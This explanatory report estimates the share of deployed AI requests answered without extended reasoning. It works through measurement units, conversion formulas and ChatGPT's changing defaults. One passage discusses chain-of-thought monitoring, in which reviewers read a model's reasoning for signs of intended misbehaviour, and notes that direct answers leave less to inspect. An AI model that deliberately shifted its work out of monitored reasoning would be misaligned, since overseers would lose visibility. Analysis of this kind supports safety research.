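# How much deployed AI use is answered without extended reasoning

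## What it means for an AI system to answer without extended reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can start writing an answer at once or first generate separate text in which they work on the problem. That separate text is *extended reasoning* (companies also call it "thinking" or a "chain of thought"), and a reply without it is a *direct answer*. Many current models can do both, and which one a person gets depends on the product, its settings and sometimes the question.

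The *direct-answer share* is the fraction of AI use that models answer without extended reasoning. No published figure covers the whole market, so people outside the AI companies have to estimate the share from company disclosures, default settings and traffic data.

### One question, answered twice

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a piece of a longer one. To write a reply, the model takes all the text so far, computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats until the reply ends.

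Companies also charge developers by the token. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens (the text that goes in) and $40 per million output tokens for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). *Reasoning tokens*, which a model generates during extended reasoning, usually count as output, so developers pay the higher price for them.

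Google's developer guide *Gemini 思考* includes a sample run on a short logic puzzle. Three neighbours, Alice, Bob and Carol, have one house each, and the houses are red, green and blue. The red house is not Alice's, the green one is not Bob's, and Carol's is neither red nor green. The model has to work out who lives where. (Carol has the blue house, which leaves green for Alice and red for Bob.) The question was 62 tokens long, and the model generated 297 reasoning tokens and then an answer of 171 tokens.

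If a model answers this puzzle directly, its first token is already part of the answer. If the reply opens with Alice, the model has to write "green" before it has written anything about Carol, although Alice's house depends on Carol's. If it reasons first, it can write down that Carol must have the blue house and use that line in computing every later token. A current model would very likely solve a puzzle this small either way. On a long proof or a tricky bug, answering directly often fails. As Anthropic's *Thinking* puts it, a model that answers in a single pass gets "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

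The table below compares the two routes. The direct run is hypothetical and assumes the same 171-token answer with no reasoning before it. The costs use the prices of Claude Opus 5, which can answer either way, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Claude would split the text into a somewhat different number of tokens than Gemini did. The times assume 100 tokens per second, which is a round number, not a measurement.

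| | Direct answer | Answer after extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 62 | 62 |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 297 |
| Answer tokens | 171 | 171 |
| Cost | $0.0046 | $0.0120 |
| Wait before the answer begins | almost none | about 3 seconds |
| Time until the answer ends | about 1.7 seconds | about 4.7 seconds |
| Left to inspect | the question and the answer | the question, the answer, a count of reasoning tokens and, if the developer asks for it, a summary of the reasoning |

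So reasoning makes this reply about 2.6 times as expensive, a small difference for one question but a significant one for a company that handles a hundred million. The 297 reasoning tokens here are near the bottom of the range, since OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. With 20,000 reasoning tokens, the same assumptions give a wait of more than three minutes and a cost of about 50 cents, over a hundred times that of the direct answer. If a developer sets the output cap too low, the model can reach it before starting the answer, and the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

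Easy questions can use many reasoning tokens too. Google Cloud's *思考型*, another developer guide, includes sample output for the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, in which reasoning took 886 of the 1,525 tokens. A sample summary for the same equation suggests what that reasoning involves. The model factors the expression, checks the result with the quadratic formula and again by completing the square, and then substitutes x = −2 into the original equation.

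### Five terms

- A *reasoning model* is a model whose developer trained it to produce extended reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is one, and it has no direct mode at all: OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests, returns an error if a request tries to turn reasoning off. Databricks, a data-platform company that hosts other firms' models, labels models that always reason "reasoning only".
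- A *hybrid model* is a single model that can answer either directly or with extended reasoning. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, but a developer can switch that off.
- *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much extended reasoning a model does. OpenAI uses seven levels, from "none" through "medium" to "max", and each model accepts only some of them.
- A *router* is software that sends each request to a faster or a more deliberate model or mode. ChatGPT gained one with GPT-5 in August 2025, as 9to5Mac recounts.
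- *Adaptive thinking* is an arrangement in which the model itself determines, request by request, whether and how long to reason. In Anthropic's *Steering thinking* the example is a simple factual question, which may get a reply with no reasoning, while a tricky debugging task sets off a long stretch of it.

A router and adaptive thinking can look identical to the user. A router is separate software that chooses whether to use extended reasoning, and it runs before any model starts work. With adaptive thinking, that choice is part of what the model generates.

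### Able to reason, did reason, showed its reasoning

People often confuse whether a model can reason, whether it reasoned on a given request, and whether the user can read the reasoning. Confusing these biases an estimate in a predictable direction.

Claude Opus 4.8 can reason, but on Anthropic's API it does so only when the developer's request turns thinking on. Counting every request to Opus 4.8 as reasoned therefore overstates the use of reasoning and understates the share of direct answers.

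A model may answer directly even when reasoning is switched on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a testing tool whose documentation compares how companies' reasoning settings behave. AISI's *Reasoning* describes the effort setting for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as a ceiling, so these models may generate no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, even at higher levels. Conversely, a tester who asks for "none" on Claude Opus 5.5 still gets reasoning, because that model's reasoning can't be turned off and AISI's tool omits the instruction.

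A count of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google both return with each response, is better evidence of extended reasoning than a record of settings or the mere presence of a reasoning block. Google attaches an encrypted signature to every reasoning block, however little reasoning the model did, and a Gemini model at its "minimal" level uses as close to zero reasoning tokens as it can. Such cases are borderline, and anyone making an estimate has to assign them to one mode and state which.

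What the user sees is the least reliable guide to whether a model reasoned before answering. Anthropic's API never returns the raw reasoning. It returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning in both cases, so the billed token count does not match the visible text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, and Google returns only the final output by default. Some models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, print their reasoning in full. But in most of the large commercial products, a model may have generated thousands of reasoning tokens before a reply that shows none, so counting such replies as direct answers would overstate the direct-answer share.

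### Working inside a direct answer

A direct answer can still show its working. Anthropic's documentation has a model find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary of its reasoning contains three lines of Euclid's algorithm:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The divisor is 21. With reasoning switched off, a model could write the same three lines in its reply before the result and get much of the same benefit, because it could use each line to compute the next. Google Cloud warns developers that two of its Gemini 2.5 models may do something similar, producing text in the style of reasoning even when the reasoning budget is zero. Such a reply is still a direct answer, because the model produced no separate reasoning before it. Anthropic's description of single-pass answers therefore fits a one-line reply well but a long worked solution less well.

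Direct answers and reasoned ones differ in how a model is used, not in its architecture, which is the layout of the network and how computation flows through it. For example, when a developer switches off thinking on Claude Opus 5, the same model answers.

The confusion dates from when OpenAI sold the two modes as separate products and a model's name was enough to determine its mode. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* still contrasts reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini with "GPT models" such as GPT-4.1. The name is no longer enough for a hybrid model, which can run in either mode.

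A model's architecture affects how good its direct answers can be. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the usual way to give it more computation on a problem is to have it write more tokens. Researchers have been working on alternatives such as "recurrent depth", which lets a model run several rounds of processing on a query without writing out each step (Webtekno, *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*). Such a model could work on a question for a long time and still give what counts here as a direct answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, as does a base model that predicts text more accurately. Over time, "direct" may therefore become a poorer guide to how much computation went into a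 reply, though it will still indicate whether the model wrote out any reasoning.

### Why the share matters

The scores that companies publish for their models often come from high-effort settings. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored half a point apart on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, both at maximum effort, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI a lansat modelele GPT-6.2 Astra şi Sol*. AISI lists "medium" as the default for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, three steps below the maximum. One launch is weak evidence of an industry habit, but companies have an obvious motive to report their best setting, and direct answers are even further from that setting than the default is. Published scores therefore become less representative of the AI people use as the share of direct answers grows.

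Safety checks are a second reason. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They called this method promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. Such checks are now in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews both another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. When a model answers directly, the reviewer has only the actions and the reply, including any working shown in the reply. If models also get better at hard tasks without written reasoning, as OpenAI's results suggest, more of the work worth checking could be done without reasoning text to review.

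The share of requests answered without extended reasoning also affects how much computation a system uses, since every reasoning token takes computation whether or not anyone reads it. Suppose nine requests in ten get a direct answer of 171 tokens, and the tenth gets 10,000 reasoning tokens followed by an answer of the same length. The tenth request accounts for about 87% of the output tokens. If two requests in ten get extended reasoning instead of one, total output rises by roughly 85%, even though the number of users and questions stays the same.

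## Choosing what to count: users, requests, tokens or tasks

The share of AI use that gets a direct answer, meaning one without extended reasoning, can vary widely with the unit counted, even for the same traffic. An invented service, for example, has 1,000 users on a given day. Nine hundred of them never use extended reasoning, and they send 7,000 requests for 3,500 small tasks, or two requests per task. A request is one call to a model, and a chat message usually makes one. The other 100 users are programmers whose coding agents send 3,000 requests for 100 tasks, or 30 requests per task, and the model reasons before answering half of those requests. A direct answer uses 200 output tokens, and a *reasoned request*, meaning one with extended reasoning, uses 2,000.

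| Unit | What the share measures | With reasoning | Direct only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | exposure: how many people ever get a reasoned answer | 10% | 90% |
| Requests | answers given: how often a model reasons before replying | 15% | 85% |
| Output tokens | computing load: where the processing goes | 64% | 36% |
| Tasks | work done: how many jobs involve any reasoning | 3% | 97% |

So the direct-answer share of this service is 36% or 97%, depending on what is counted. The user figure is also ambiguous. All 100 programmers get both direct and reasoned answers, so 90% of users get only direct answers, but 100% get at least one. Tasks can also mix the two. A single request nearly always gets one or the other, so requests are the best unit for a headline figure.

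Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. In the poll behind Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of recent AI users had looked up information and 30% had asked for advice. But when OpenAI counted ChatGPT messages, practical guidance was more common than information seeking. Epoch AI suspects that people asking for guidance send more follow-up questions, which would give them more weight in a count of messages than in a count of people.

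Tokens are a better guide to computing load than requests. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.1 billion requests to a platform that hosts AI models. Over two months, requests to one popular model, DeepSeek-V3, held roughly steady, but the number of tokens dropped and the number of running copies of the model closely followed.

Tasks are the hardest unit to observe, since few logs record where one task ends and the next begins. Conversations are a rough substitute. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined traffic on Alibaba's cloud service, including almost two million requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 over 12 hours. They traced nearly 10% of those requests to conversations with several turns. If each remaining request was its own conversation, those with several turns made up only about 3% of all conversations. They warn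 that their matching is imprecise, and some conversations will have started before the 12 hours or ended after them.

### From users to requests

Some published figures are shares of users, such as the daily ones that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for ChatGPT in remarks quoted by Willison (2025). Converting a user share to a share of requests takes two more numbers:

reasoned-request share = u × k × r

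Here u is the share of users who use reasoning at all, k is the number of requests they send relative to the average user, and r is the fraction of their requests on which the model reasons. If N users send an average of m requests each, they send N × m in total. The u × N users who use reasoning send an average of k × m requests each, so the model reasons on u × N × k × m × r requests. Dividing by N × m gives u × k × r, the share of all requests on which the model reasons.

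In the invented service, the average user sends 10 requests and a programmer sends 30, so k is 3. The formula gives 0.10 × 3 × 0.5, or 15%, which is above u. If the same 10% of users instead sent 1.5 times as many requests as average and used reasoning for only one in five, the result would be 0.10 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 3%, well below u. The request share exceeds the user share whenever k × r is greater than 1. The request share can never exceed r, because u × k is the fraction of all requests that come from these users, which can't be more than 100%.

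The evidence on k is mixed. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in July 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day after six months of use. If experienced users are also the ones who turn on reasoning, k is above 1. But Nixon and colleagues compared three heavily used models and found the longest gaps between a user's requests on DeepSeek R1, perhaps because people were waiting for long outputs and reading them. That would lower k for people who use reasoning in a chat window, but not for automated agents.

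Among developers and companies, k can be very large. In one general-purpose workload that Xiang and colleagues studied, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A client may be one person or an application with many users. When usage is this uneven, the user share puts almost no limit on the request share. If only those 29 clients used reasoning, and they used it on every request, u would be 1.2%, k about 75, and the reasoned-request share 90%. If every client except those 29 used it on every request, u would be 98.8% and the reasoned-request share 10%.

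All three inputs also have to cover the same period, because u can change with the length of the period. Suppose the same people use a service every day and 5% of them use reasoning on any given day. Over a week, u is still 5% if it is the same 5% each day, but 35% if it is a different 5% every day. The request share is the same in both cases. A k measured over a month should not be combined with a daily u.

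### From tokens to requests

The conversion from tokens requires T, the share of tokens that belong to reasoned requests, and R, the average length of a reasoned request divided by the average length of a direct one.

reasoned-request share = T / (T + (1 − T) × R)

Suppose a model reasons on 10% of requests, and those requests are 20 times as long as the rest. For every 100 requests, the 10 with reasoning contribute 10 × 20 = 200 units of length and the other 90 contribute 90, so requests with reasoning account for 200 of 290 units, or 69% of tokens. The formula converts a share of tokens back into a share of requests. If requests with reasoning have 50% of the tokens and are 10 times as long as the rest, their share of requests is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 10), or about 9%.

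The next table gives the share of requests for other combinations.

| Reasoned requests' share of tokens (T) | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 75% | 60% | 38% | 23% | 13% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 47% | 31% |

The result is very sensitive to R, which is usually the number an outsider knows least about. In the DeepSeek R1 traffic on Alibaba's service, the reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer, making the whole output up to five times as long. That suggests an R of about 5, assuming direct answers are as long as the answers that follow reasoning. R will differ for other models. The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models* reports tests by Nous Research, an AI developer, in which open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's used 1.5 to 4 times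 as many tokens as those of OpenAI and xAI, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. R also changes over time. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred within a year.

R has to be a ratio of means, not medians. Suppose nine reasoned requests take 500 tokens each and a tenth request takes 20,000. The median is 500 tokens, but the mean is 2,450. If direct answers take 200 tokens each, R is 2.5 using the medians and about 12 using the means. With T at 50%, using the medians would give a reasoned share of requests of 29%, but the true figure is under 8%.

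A bigger problem is that many token counts include the input. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that by late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Totals from Nixon and colleagues give similar averages, about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. If a direct answer has 200 tokens and a reasoned output has 1,000, each after a 6,000-token prompt, R is 5 when only output is counted but about 1.1 (7,000 / 6,200) when input is included. If reasoned requests made up 50% of output tokens, they would then be 17% of requests, but if they made up 50% of all tokens, they would be 47%.

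Even that assumes that requests with and without reasoning have equally long prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens, far more than other uses. If reasoning is used mostly for programming, and prompts are 20,000 tokens long there and 2,000 elsewhere, R on all tokens rises back to about 9.5, and a 50% share of tokens for reasoning means roughly 10% of requests. When input tokens are counted, R depends more on who uses reasoning than on how long the reasoning is.

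The formula also assumes that T covers the whole output of reasoned requests. Some sources may count only the reasoning tokens, not the answers that follow. If reasoning is four times as long as the answer, multiplying such a figure by 1.25 gives the total needed for the formula.

### Rules for the awkward cases

Some requests do not fit clearly into either class, and an estimator should set a rule for them before counting. In an invented log of 1,000 requests, reasoning was off for 400, and the model reasoned before answering 250. The other 350 are harder to classify. Of these, 200 ran at "minimal" effort with no token counts in the log. In another 100, the model could reason but generated no reasoning tokens, and in the last 50 it began replying before it had finished reasoning.

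Minimal effort is different from no effort. Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type* says that OpenAI's models do no reasoning at "none", and it lists "minimal" as a separate value. Thinking can't be turned off completely on Gemini 3 Flash, and Google says that at "minimal" the model probably won't think but may. If a log has reasoning-token counts, any request with a count above zero is reasoned. If it has only settings, the better rule is to count "minimal" requests as direct and also publish the result with them counted as reasoned. The choice can reclassify a lot of traffic at once, since Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "minimal" as the default for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

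When a reasoning model skips reasoning, the request is direct.

Replies that start before the model has finished reasoning need more care to classify. Google's interface returns a response as a series of steps in time order, including reasoning, calls to outside tools and pieces of output, so text can reach the user between two stretches of reasoning. A line such as "I'll check the figures" is not an answer, so a request that continues with reasoning and then a result counts as reasoned. If the model gives its full answer first and reasons only about what to do next, the answer counts as direct. OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 generation of models describes answering side questions without losing track of a broader task. If a side question is sent as its own request, that request should be classified by its own reasoning tokens, regardless of the main task.

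If all 50 early replies in the log were only progress notes, 700 of the 1,000 requests are direct under these rules. Under the same assumption, changing one rule at a time gives the following results.

| Counting rule | Direct requests | Direct-answer share |
|---|---|---|
| The rules above | 700 | 70% |
| "Minimal" counts as reasoned | 500 | 50% |
| Skipped reasoning counts as reasoned | 600 | 60% |
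| Early replies count as direct | 750 | 75% |

If "minimal" and skipped reasoning are both counted as reasoned, the share drops to 40%. Two careful people could therefore report 40% and 75% from the same log, and a reader who didn't know their counting rules might mistake the gap for a real difference between services.

Some requests never get an answer because the model reaches its output cap while still reasoning. They belong in a count of tokens but not in a count of answers.

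An agent's task often mixes direct requests, which are answered without extended reasoning, with reasoned ones. This doesn't complicate the share of requests, because each request is counted separately, but it can change the share of tasks considerably. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 60 are entirely direct, 10 are entirely reasoned and 30 are mixed, with reasoning on a quarter of the requests in each mixed task. The direct share is 60% if one reasoned request makes a task reasoned, 90% if each task is classified by the majority of its requests, and 82.5% if the direct fraction is averaged across tasks. It is most informative to report the three groups separately and call a task direct only if every request in it was answered directly.

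That strict definition affects comparisons between years, because the share of entirely direct tasks will fall as agents take on longer jobs, even if models reason on the same share of requests. If a model reasons on 5% of requests, each independent of the others, a one-request task has a 5% chance of including any reasoning and a 40-request task has an 87% chance.

### A checklist for published figures

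- **Unit.** Is it a share of users, requests, tokens or tasks? If tokens, does it include input, and does it cover whole outputs or only reasoning tokens?
- **Population.** Whose use does it cover? OpenAI's public data on how individuals use ChatGPT, for example, come from a sample of messages on Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. They leave out the accounts that organisations manage, so a share based on them would not describe company use.
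- **Period.** When was the traffic, and over what window did the source count users? The OpenAI sample runs from July 2024 to September 2026, long enough for an average over the whole of it to hide a large change.
- **Capability or actual use.** Did the models reason, or could they have? Aubakirova and colleagues' finding that over half of OpenRouter's tokens went through reasoning models in late 2025 is about capability, since it includes requests on which those models answered directly. For tools they do separate the two, counting requests in which a model called a tool apart from those that only made one available.

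## Reading ChatGPT's usage figures and default settings

The best public evidence on how many ChatGPT users get extended reasoning is a short post by Sam Altman on 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-5. He wrote that the share of users using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on Plus, the $20-a-month subscription. He gave no figures for the other plans. OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning at the time, and Altman expected the use of reasoning to "greatly increase over time" (Dataconomy, 2025). He used the figures as examples in an argument about computing capacity, and promised to explain how OpenAI would divide that capacity, for example between ChatGPT and the API or between existing and new users.

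Commentators have interpreted these figures differently. Willison (2025) took the earlier numbers as a sign of how few people had used ChatGPT's old model menu to switch from GPT-4o, then the default. That seems right, since until GPT-5 users had to select a reasoning model by hand. Stokel-Walker, in *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, took the later Plus number to mean that "only one in four paying users are asking for thoroughness". That goes too far, because GPT-5's router could turn on reasoning automatically, so some of the 24% will have got it without asking. Pplware's *OpenAI predefine o modelo mais barato para utilizadores gratuitos no ChatGPT* reported the free figure as a 7% increase, but the share had grown at least sevenfold.

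### What Altman left open

Altman did not say which group of users the 7% is a share of. The figure most naturally means that 7% of the free users who opened ChatGPT on a given day used reasoning. But OpenAI usually reports users by the week, so he could have divided one day's reasoning users by everyone active that week. If half of a week's users open ChatGPT on any one day, 7% of weekly users would be 14% of that day's users, and the estimates below would double.

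He also gave no message counts. Someone who got one reasoned reply among thirty counts the same as someone who used reasoning all day.

The later figures also come from an unusual week. They can only cover the first few days of GPT-5, and 10 August was a Sunday. People try out a new product when it launches, which would raise the share for a while. But OpenAI often releases models in stages, and if some people did not have GPT-5 yet, the figures would understate what the router did once everyone had it. Paying users may also ask ChatGPT fewer hard questions from work at a weekend. It is hard to tell which of these effects was largest.

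Altman's sentence does not name a cause either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the whole rise to the router. The router probably caused most of the rise on the free plan, where hardly anyone had used reasoning before. On Plus, the higher limits and the publicity around the launch could also have contributed.

### From users to messages

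The share of requests that get reasoning is u × k × r, where u is the share of users who use reasoning, k is the number of requests they make relative to the average user, and r is the fraction of their requests that get reasoning. In ordinary chat, this is also roughly the share of messages that get reasoning.

Altman supplied u, but k and r are assumptions. If free users who get reasoning on a given day send twice as many messages as the average free user (k = 2), and the model reasons on half of those messages (r = 0.5), the reasoned share on the free plan is 0.07 × 2 × 0.5, or 7%. For Plus, k should be lower, because a quarter of users can't be as far from the average as a group of 7%. The larger group also probably includes more people who got reasoning only occasionally, which lowers r. With k at 1.5 and r at 0.4, the reasoned share on Plus is 0.24 × 1.5 × 0.4, or about 14%.

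Other assumptions are just as defensible, and the results vary a lot:

| Case | Free: k and r | Free: reasoned messages | Plus: k and r | Plus: reasoned messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 and 0.2 | 1.4% | 1 and 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Central | 2 and 0.5 | 7% | 1.5 and 0.4 | 14% |
| High | 3 and 0.8 | 17% | 2 and 0.8 | 38% |

In the low case, everyone sends five messages a day and each reasoning user gets reasoning on exactly one of them. With an average of five messages the share can't go lower, because a person needs at least one reasoned message to count as a reasoning user at all. In the high case, the reasoning users are also the heavy users, and they get reasoning nearly all the time. (A k of 3 on Plus would mean that 24% of subscribers sent 72% of the messages, which seems too concentrated, so the table stops at 2.)

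If Altman was counting each day's active users, then roughly 83% to 99% of messages on the free plan and 62% to 95% on Plus were therefore answered without extended reasoning in August 2025.

There is some reason to favour the lower reasoned shares. Willison quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that a similar router for sensitive conversations works message by message. A person who sends many messages therefore has many chances of getting at least one reasoned reply, which is enough to count as a "reasoning user" that day. Suppose a router sends a random 2% of messages to reasoning. A person who sends 2 messages that day has a 4% chance of counting as a reasoning user, and a person who sends 20 has a 33% chance. If half the users send 2 messages and half send 20, about 19% of users count as reasoning users, although only 2% of messages are answered with reasoning.

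Routing isn't random in practice, because hard questions tend to come in runs, as when a student works through a problem sheet, and some users selected reasoning themselves. Both raise r, so the true shares were probably higher than the random model gives. But a central r of 0.5 for free users looks high if the router made most of the selections.

The same argument applies to the comparison with the weeks before GPT-5. Under the old menu, someone who picked a reasoning model might have stayed on it for most of the day. In those weeks 7% of Plus users used reasoning, and if r was 0.8 for them and k was 1.5, reasoning accounted for about 8% of messages. The central estimate after the launch is 14%, so on these assumptions the share of messages rose only about 1.7 times, while the share of Plus users using reasoning more than tripled.

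### From the model menu to the router and back

The way ChatGPT users access extended reasoning has changed three times since mid-2025. The table covers ordinary chat on the individual plans. Go costs less than Plus, and Pro costs the most.

| Period | Free, and later Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o, unless the user picked a reasoning model | GPT-4o, unless the user picked a reasoning model |
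| 7 August to 11 December 2025 | A router chose between quick and reasoned replies | A router chose between quick and reasoned replies |
| 11 December 2025 to August 2026 | An Instant model, unless the user selected Thinking | The router, with a switch to turn it off |
| Since August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, unless the user selects Think | A slider from Instant upward |

Stokel-Walker notes that AI companies tended to offer the quicker, cheaper models first and make people opt in to reasoning. To do so from the manual menu, ChatGPT users had to know that o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not, which the names did not make clear, and then judge which one a question needed. Altman's earlier figures, under 1% and 7%, are the best available measure of how many people choose a reasoning model when nothing prompts them to.

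GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models at once, according to 9to5Mac, and the router began choosing the model for users. OpenAI wanted the router to replace a cluttered menu, which Altman had already admitted the company disliked as much as its users did. Many regular users were still unhappy with the launch. Some missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for paying users after users campaigned for it, and others disliked having software choose their model.

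On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI's stated reason from the release note: "To maximize choice". From then on, these users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select Thinking from the tools menu in the message box if they wanted reasoning. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

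The technology magazine WIRED, which spotted the change, reported a different motive, as summarised by The Decoder. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. Daily users are one of OpenAI's main measures of success. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

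Journalists also point to cost as a reason for the change. The Decoder notes that sending more questions to expensive models costs OpenAI money, and Gizmodo calls the change a cost-saving measure. Neither cites anyone at OpenAI for this explanation, but it fits what Altman had written in August about capacity.

OpenAI's stated reason is the least convincing of these. According to the release note, free users could "still" choose reasoning, which suggests that they gained no new option. OpenAI could also have kept the router and added a switch to turn it off, which paying users had by the following June. The feedback OpenAI described and the drop in daily use WIRED's source described may well both come from people disliking the wait. But the claim about daily use comes from a single unnamed source, and OpenAI has not published numbers that would confirm it.

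OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button, which cuts off the model's reasoning and produces a reply at once. When a user presses it, the message still has some reasoning tokens, so it counts as reasoned under this report's rules.

OpenAI did not publish a new usage share after the December change, but the limits at the time give a rough ceiling for free users. Pplware reports that free accounts could use reasoning once a day, against 3,000 times a week on Plus. If free users sent an average of five messages on the days they used ChatGPT, reasoning could have reached at most 20% of free messages, and only if every user used it each day. If 7% of users did so, the share would have been 1.4%. If that proportion fell back to the 1% or less seen with the old manual menu, the share would have been at most 0.2%. The Plus limit works out to more than 400 messages a day, so it would rarely have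 stopped anyone.

These numbers assume an average of five messages a day and a limit that Pplware reports second-hand. Even with ten messages a day or a limit several times higher, removing the router would have left almost all free users' messages answered without extended reasoning.

### The defaults in 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's Instant model every few months but kept the split between Instant and Thinking models. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* described GPT-5.2 Instant as the variant without reasoning steps. GPT-5.3 Instant followed, and TechInformed reports that ChatGPT's Auto setting could switch between it and GPT-5.2 Thinking, depending on the task. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became the default for all users on 5 May. In June, the menu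 for paying users offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, and they could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off.

In the 24 June entry of its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant "our most-used model in ChatGPT", the same phrase it had used for GPT-5.3 Instant. This is weak evidence about actual use, because OpenAI did not say whether it was counting users or messages, and the most-used of several models can account for less than half of the total.

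Usage limits also made direct answers more likely. From 6 July, people who reached their limit on GPT-5.5 Instant or the Auto setting got a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. A hard question that Auto would have answered with reasoning could then get a quick reply from the smaller model instead.

OpenAI changed the arrangement on 6 August. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), it announced that Plus and Pro users would get a slider for how much thought goes into each reply. GPT-5.6 Sol would produce both quick and reasoned replies, which had previously come from separate models, Instant and Thinking, with noticeably different styles. Free and Go users would get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of that generation, with a Think button for harder questions. They would also get unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but limits on file uploads, images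 and other tools would remain.

The Think button and unlimited chats could move the free plan's share of direct answers in opposite directions. The button is easier to find than an entry in the old tools menu, and OpenAI's announcement shows a box headed "Get smarter answers" that offers to turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to Plus. Both should lead more people to use reasoning. Unlimited chats, however, could increase the number of messages answered without it. If free users sent 100 messages before the change, 3 of them with reasoning, and now send 130, still 3 with reasoning, the reasoned share falls from 3% to 2.3% even though people use reasoning as often as before. OpenAI has not published figures for either effect or said how many times a day a free user can press Think.

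GPT-6 reached ordinary chat on 7 October. OpenAI announced in its release notes that paid plans would use GPT-6 Sol, and that free and Go users would move to GPT-6 Luna the next day. But OpenAI's help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go on 31 October and 27 November, so either the move did not happen as planned or OpenAI had not corrected the page by then. The discrepancy matters little for the direct-answer share, because the page describes a quick default with reasoning available through a separate Think option, and the October announcement includes no automatic switching for free users.

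In the most recent change, OpenAI began giving paying users GPT-6.2 in ordinary chat on 23 November, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*. OpenAI gave no date for the Free and Go plans (*OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех*, 2026). By late November, the options in ordinary chat were as follows.

| Plan | Default model | Levels the user can select |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | The quick default, or Think |
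| Plus | GPT-6.2 | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro | GPT-6.2 | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, and a separate Pro model |

People who use ChatGPT without logging in also get GPT-5.6 Luna. It isn't clear whether Altman's percentages for free users included them.

ChatGPT's voice mode has run since July on a separate model that can listen and speak at the same time, with a smaller version for free users. In September, OpenAI connected that model to the text models, so voice mode can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or to reason through a harder question. This is a form of automatic switching, though users set the reasoning effort with the same controls as in text chat. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, reports that 250 million people a week use voice mode or dictation. Dictation only turns speech into a text message, so fewer people than that hold spoken conversations. OpenAI has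 not published how often those conversations use reasoning.

### Where paid users start

The biggest unknown for Plus and Pro is the slider's starting level for new subscribers, because OpenAI lists the levels for each plan but does not say which one is the default. Existing users keep their setting when the model changes, so someone who was on Instant with GPT-5.6 stayed on Instant with GPT-6.

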